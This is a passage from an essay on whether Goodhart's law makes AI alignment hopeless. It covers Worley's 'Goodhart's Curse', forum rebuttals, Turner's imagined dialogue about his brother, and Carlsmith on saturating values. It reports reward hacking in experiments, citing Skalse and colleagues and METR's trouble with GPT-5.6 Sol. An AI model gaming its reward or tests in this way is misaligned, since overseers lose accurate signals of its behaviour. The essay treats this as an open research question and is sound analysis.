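Some writers think the danger is much more general than these theorems show. In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, Worley argues that most proposals for aligning AI are unlikely to succeed in the limit of strong optimisation, because they optimise something observable that isn't quite what we want. This applies to an AI that infers people's values and to people who choose among AI systems by observing them. He doubts that anyone could optimise the target itself, since we only ever have observations. If he is right, it makes little practical difference whether V exists.

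Commenters on the post thought this conclusion was hasty. One noted that Goodhart's curse also applies to buying apples at a grocery shop, so the fact that it applies to a proposal doesn't show that the proposal will end in catastrophe. Another observed that the optimiser's curse makes people disappointed with their choices, but doesn't usually leave them worse off than if they hadn't tried to choose well.

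The second comment is right if every estimate is equally noisy but can fail otherwise, as its author partly acknowledged. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the action with the highest estimate leads to a bad one about nine times in ten, compared with half the time when picking at random. The article also notes that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

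A third commenter thought that "alignment" presupposes a single coherent ideal that people may not have. He suggested letting an AI optimise only when it finds a Pareto improvement across a varied set of goals. This turns the strict standard into a rule for action, which limits the damage the AI can do, as measured by any of the listed goals, but makes the AI less useful when those goals conflict.

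Worley replied to one of the others that milder optimisation reduces the bias without eliminating it. He doesn't expect it to help unless something limits how far the result can deviate from what people want. He also expects AI to improve too quickly for people to notice and correct problems. Neither Goodhart's law nor the absence of V supports this forecast about AI development.

In another forum exchange, a critic said the other side was asserting that Goodhart problems are robust instead of arguing for it. They had been discussing whether the world would benefit if one of your friends became ten times more intelligent. The critic's opponent expected it to do harm. He thought people usually achieve so little that their mistakes mostly cancel out, but a more effective person who was slightly wrong about how to do good could do real damage. He cited rulers whose intentions he thought were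 good, including Joseph Stalin when he collectivised farms and Tokugawa Iemitsu when he closed off Japan.

The critic asked whether the defender would then make his friends ten times less intelligent, since it would be surprising if people happened to be at exactly the right level. The defender more or less accepted this, saying that chimpanzees aren't in danger of extinction because one of them really wanted a lot of bananas.

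This is consistent, but the examples are weak evidence for his view. As the defender admitted, power increased those rulers' ability to act without equally increasing their ability to foresee the consequences. Greater intelligence would improve both, and whether foresight would keep up with the ability to act is an empirical question.

Another critic accepted the theorem about neglected features but questioned how freely an AI can trade one feature against another. Many things people care about tend to occur together, and it takes considerable ability to raise one without raising the others. If so, a proxy can be somewhat wrong at each level of ability and still lead to good results. This margin of error shrinks as AI systems become more capable, but they may also get better at learning what people value. The critic didn't claim to know which would happen faster. An acceptable set complicates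 this, because the margin is wider under the lenient standard than under the strict one.

Experiments don't settle the matter either. Skalse and colleagues cite a study that constructed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. They wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 shows that avoiding it has not become routine. These results suggest that reward hacking is common and sometimes avoidable, which is a good reason to test systems but far from proof of an impossibility.

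### Turner's brother

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the stronger claim that optimisation will exploit any imperfection in an AI's values until nothing valuable is left. He wrote his objection in August 2022 as an imagined dialogue with Yudkowsky and published it later, warning that by then he considered the presentation somewhat confused.

Turner believes his brother cares about him, in an imperfect human way. He also believes that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values, though it might be quite bad for other reasons. If every imperfection is fatal, then either his brother's care is perfect or Turner is wrong about what his brother would do. Turner finds it more plausible that some imperfections are not fatal.

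He makes the same point about himself. He can imagine becoming much more intelligent, and he expects he would refuse any change that he foresaw would stop him caring about his brother. He would also avoid rating an enormous number of plans and carrying out the highest-scoring one, because he already knows that this selects for errors. On this view, an agent that understands Goodhart's law can choose to avoid the kind of search that makes the law dangerous.

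The imagined Yudkowsky answers that people care about their relatives because evolution selected for it, and that an AI will be nothing like a person. Turner replies that this explains how the mechanism got there but not how it works, just as a recent trip to the repair shop doesn't explain how a car goes fast. If something in people makes imperfect care robust, we would need to know what it is before concluding that an AI can't have it. The imagined Yudkowsky also suggests that people don't search powerfully enough for the worst effects to appear, but Turner doubts that anyone has said clearly what "powerful enough" means.

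The objection works without V. Turner and his brother presumably rank some policies differently, so their values form a hackable pair. Turner claims that his life under his brother's rule would still go well, which could be true under every reasonable reading of what he wants. The case would then resemble that of the robot that was hackable with both acceptable functions but caused no harm under either.

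His evidence is much weaker than his logic. He knows by introspection what he would choose now, but neither he nor his brother has ever had the power to rearrange the world, and people are often wrong about how power would change them. Even if he is right about both of them, he has shown that some imperfect values can survive strong optimisation, which refutes a claim about all imperfect values but doesn't show that training produces values of that kind.

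Carlsmith mentions the possibility that differences between people would do little damage even under strong optimisation because people's selfish wishes saturate. Beyond some point, more resources for oneself would hardly matter and concern for others would take over. He thinks this would need evidence. He also asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too, if saturation is what protects people from one another.
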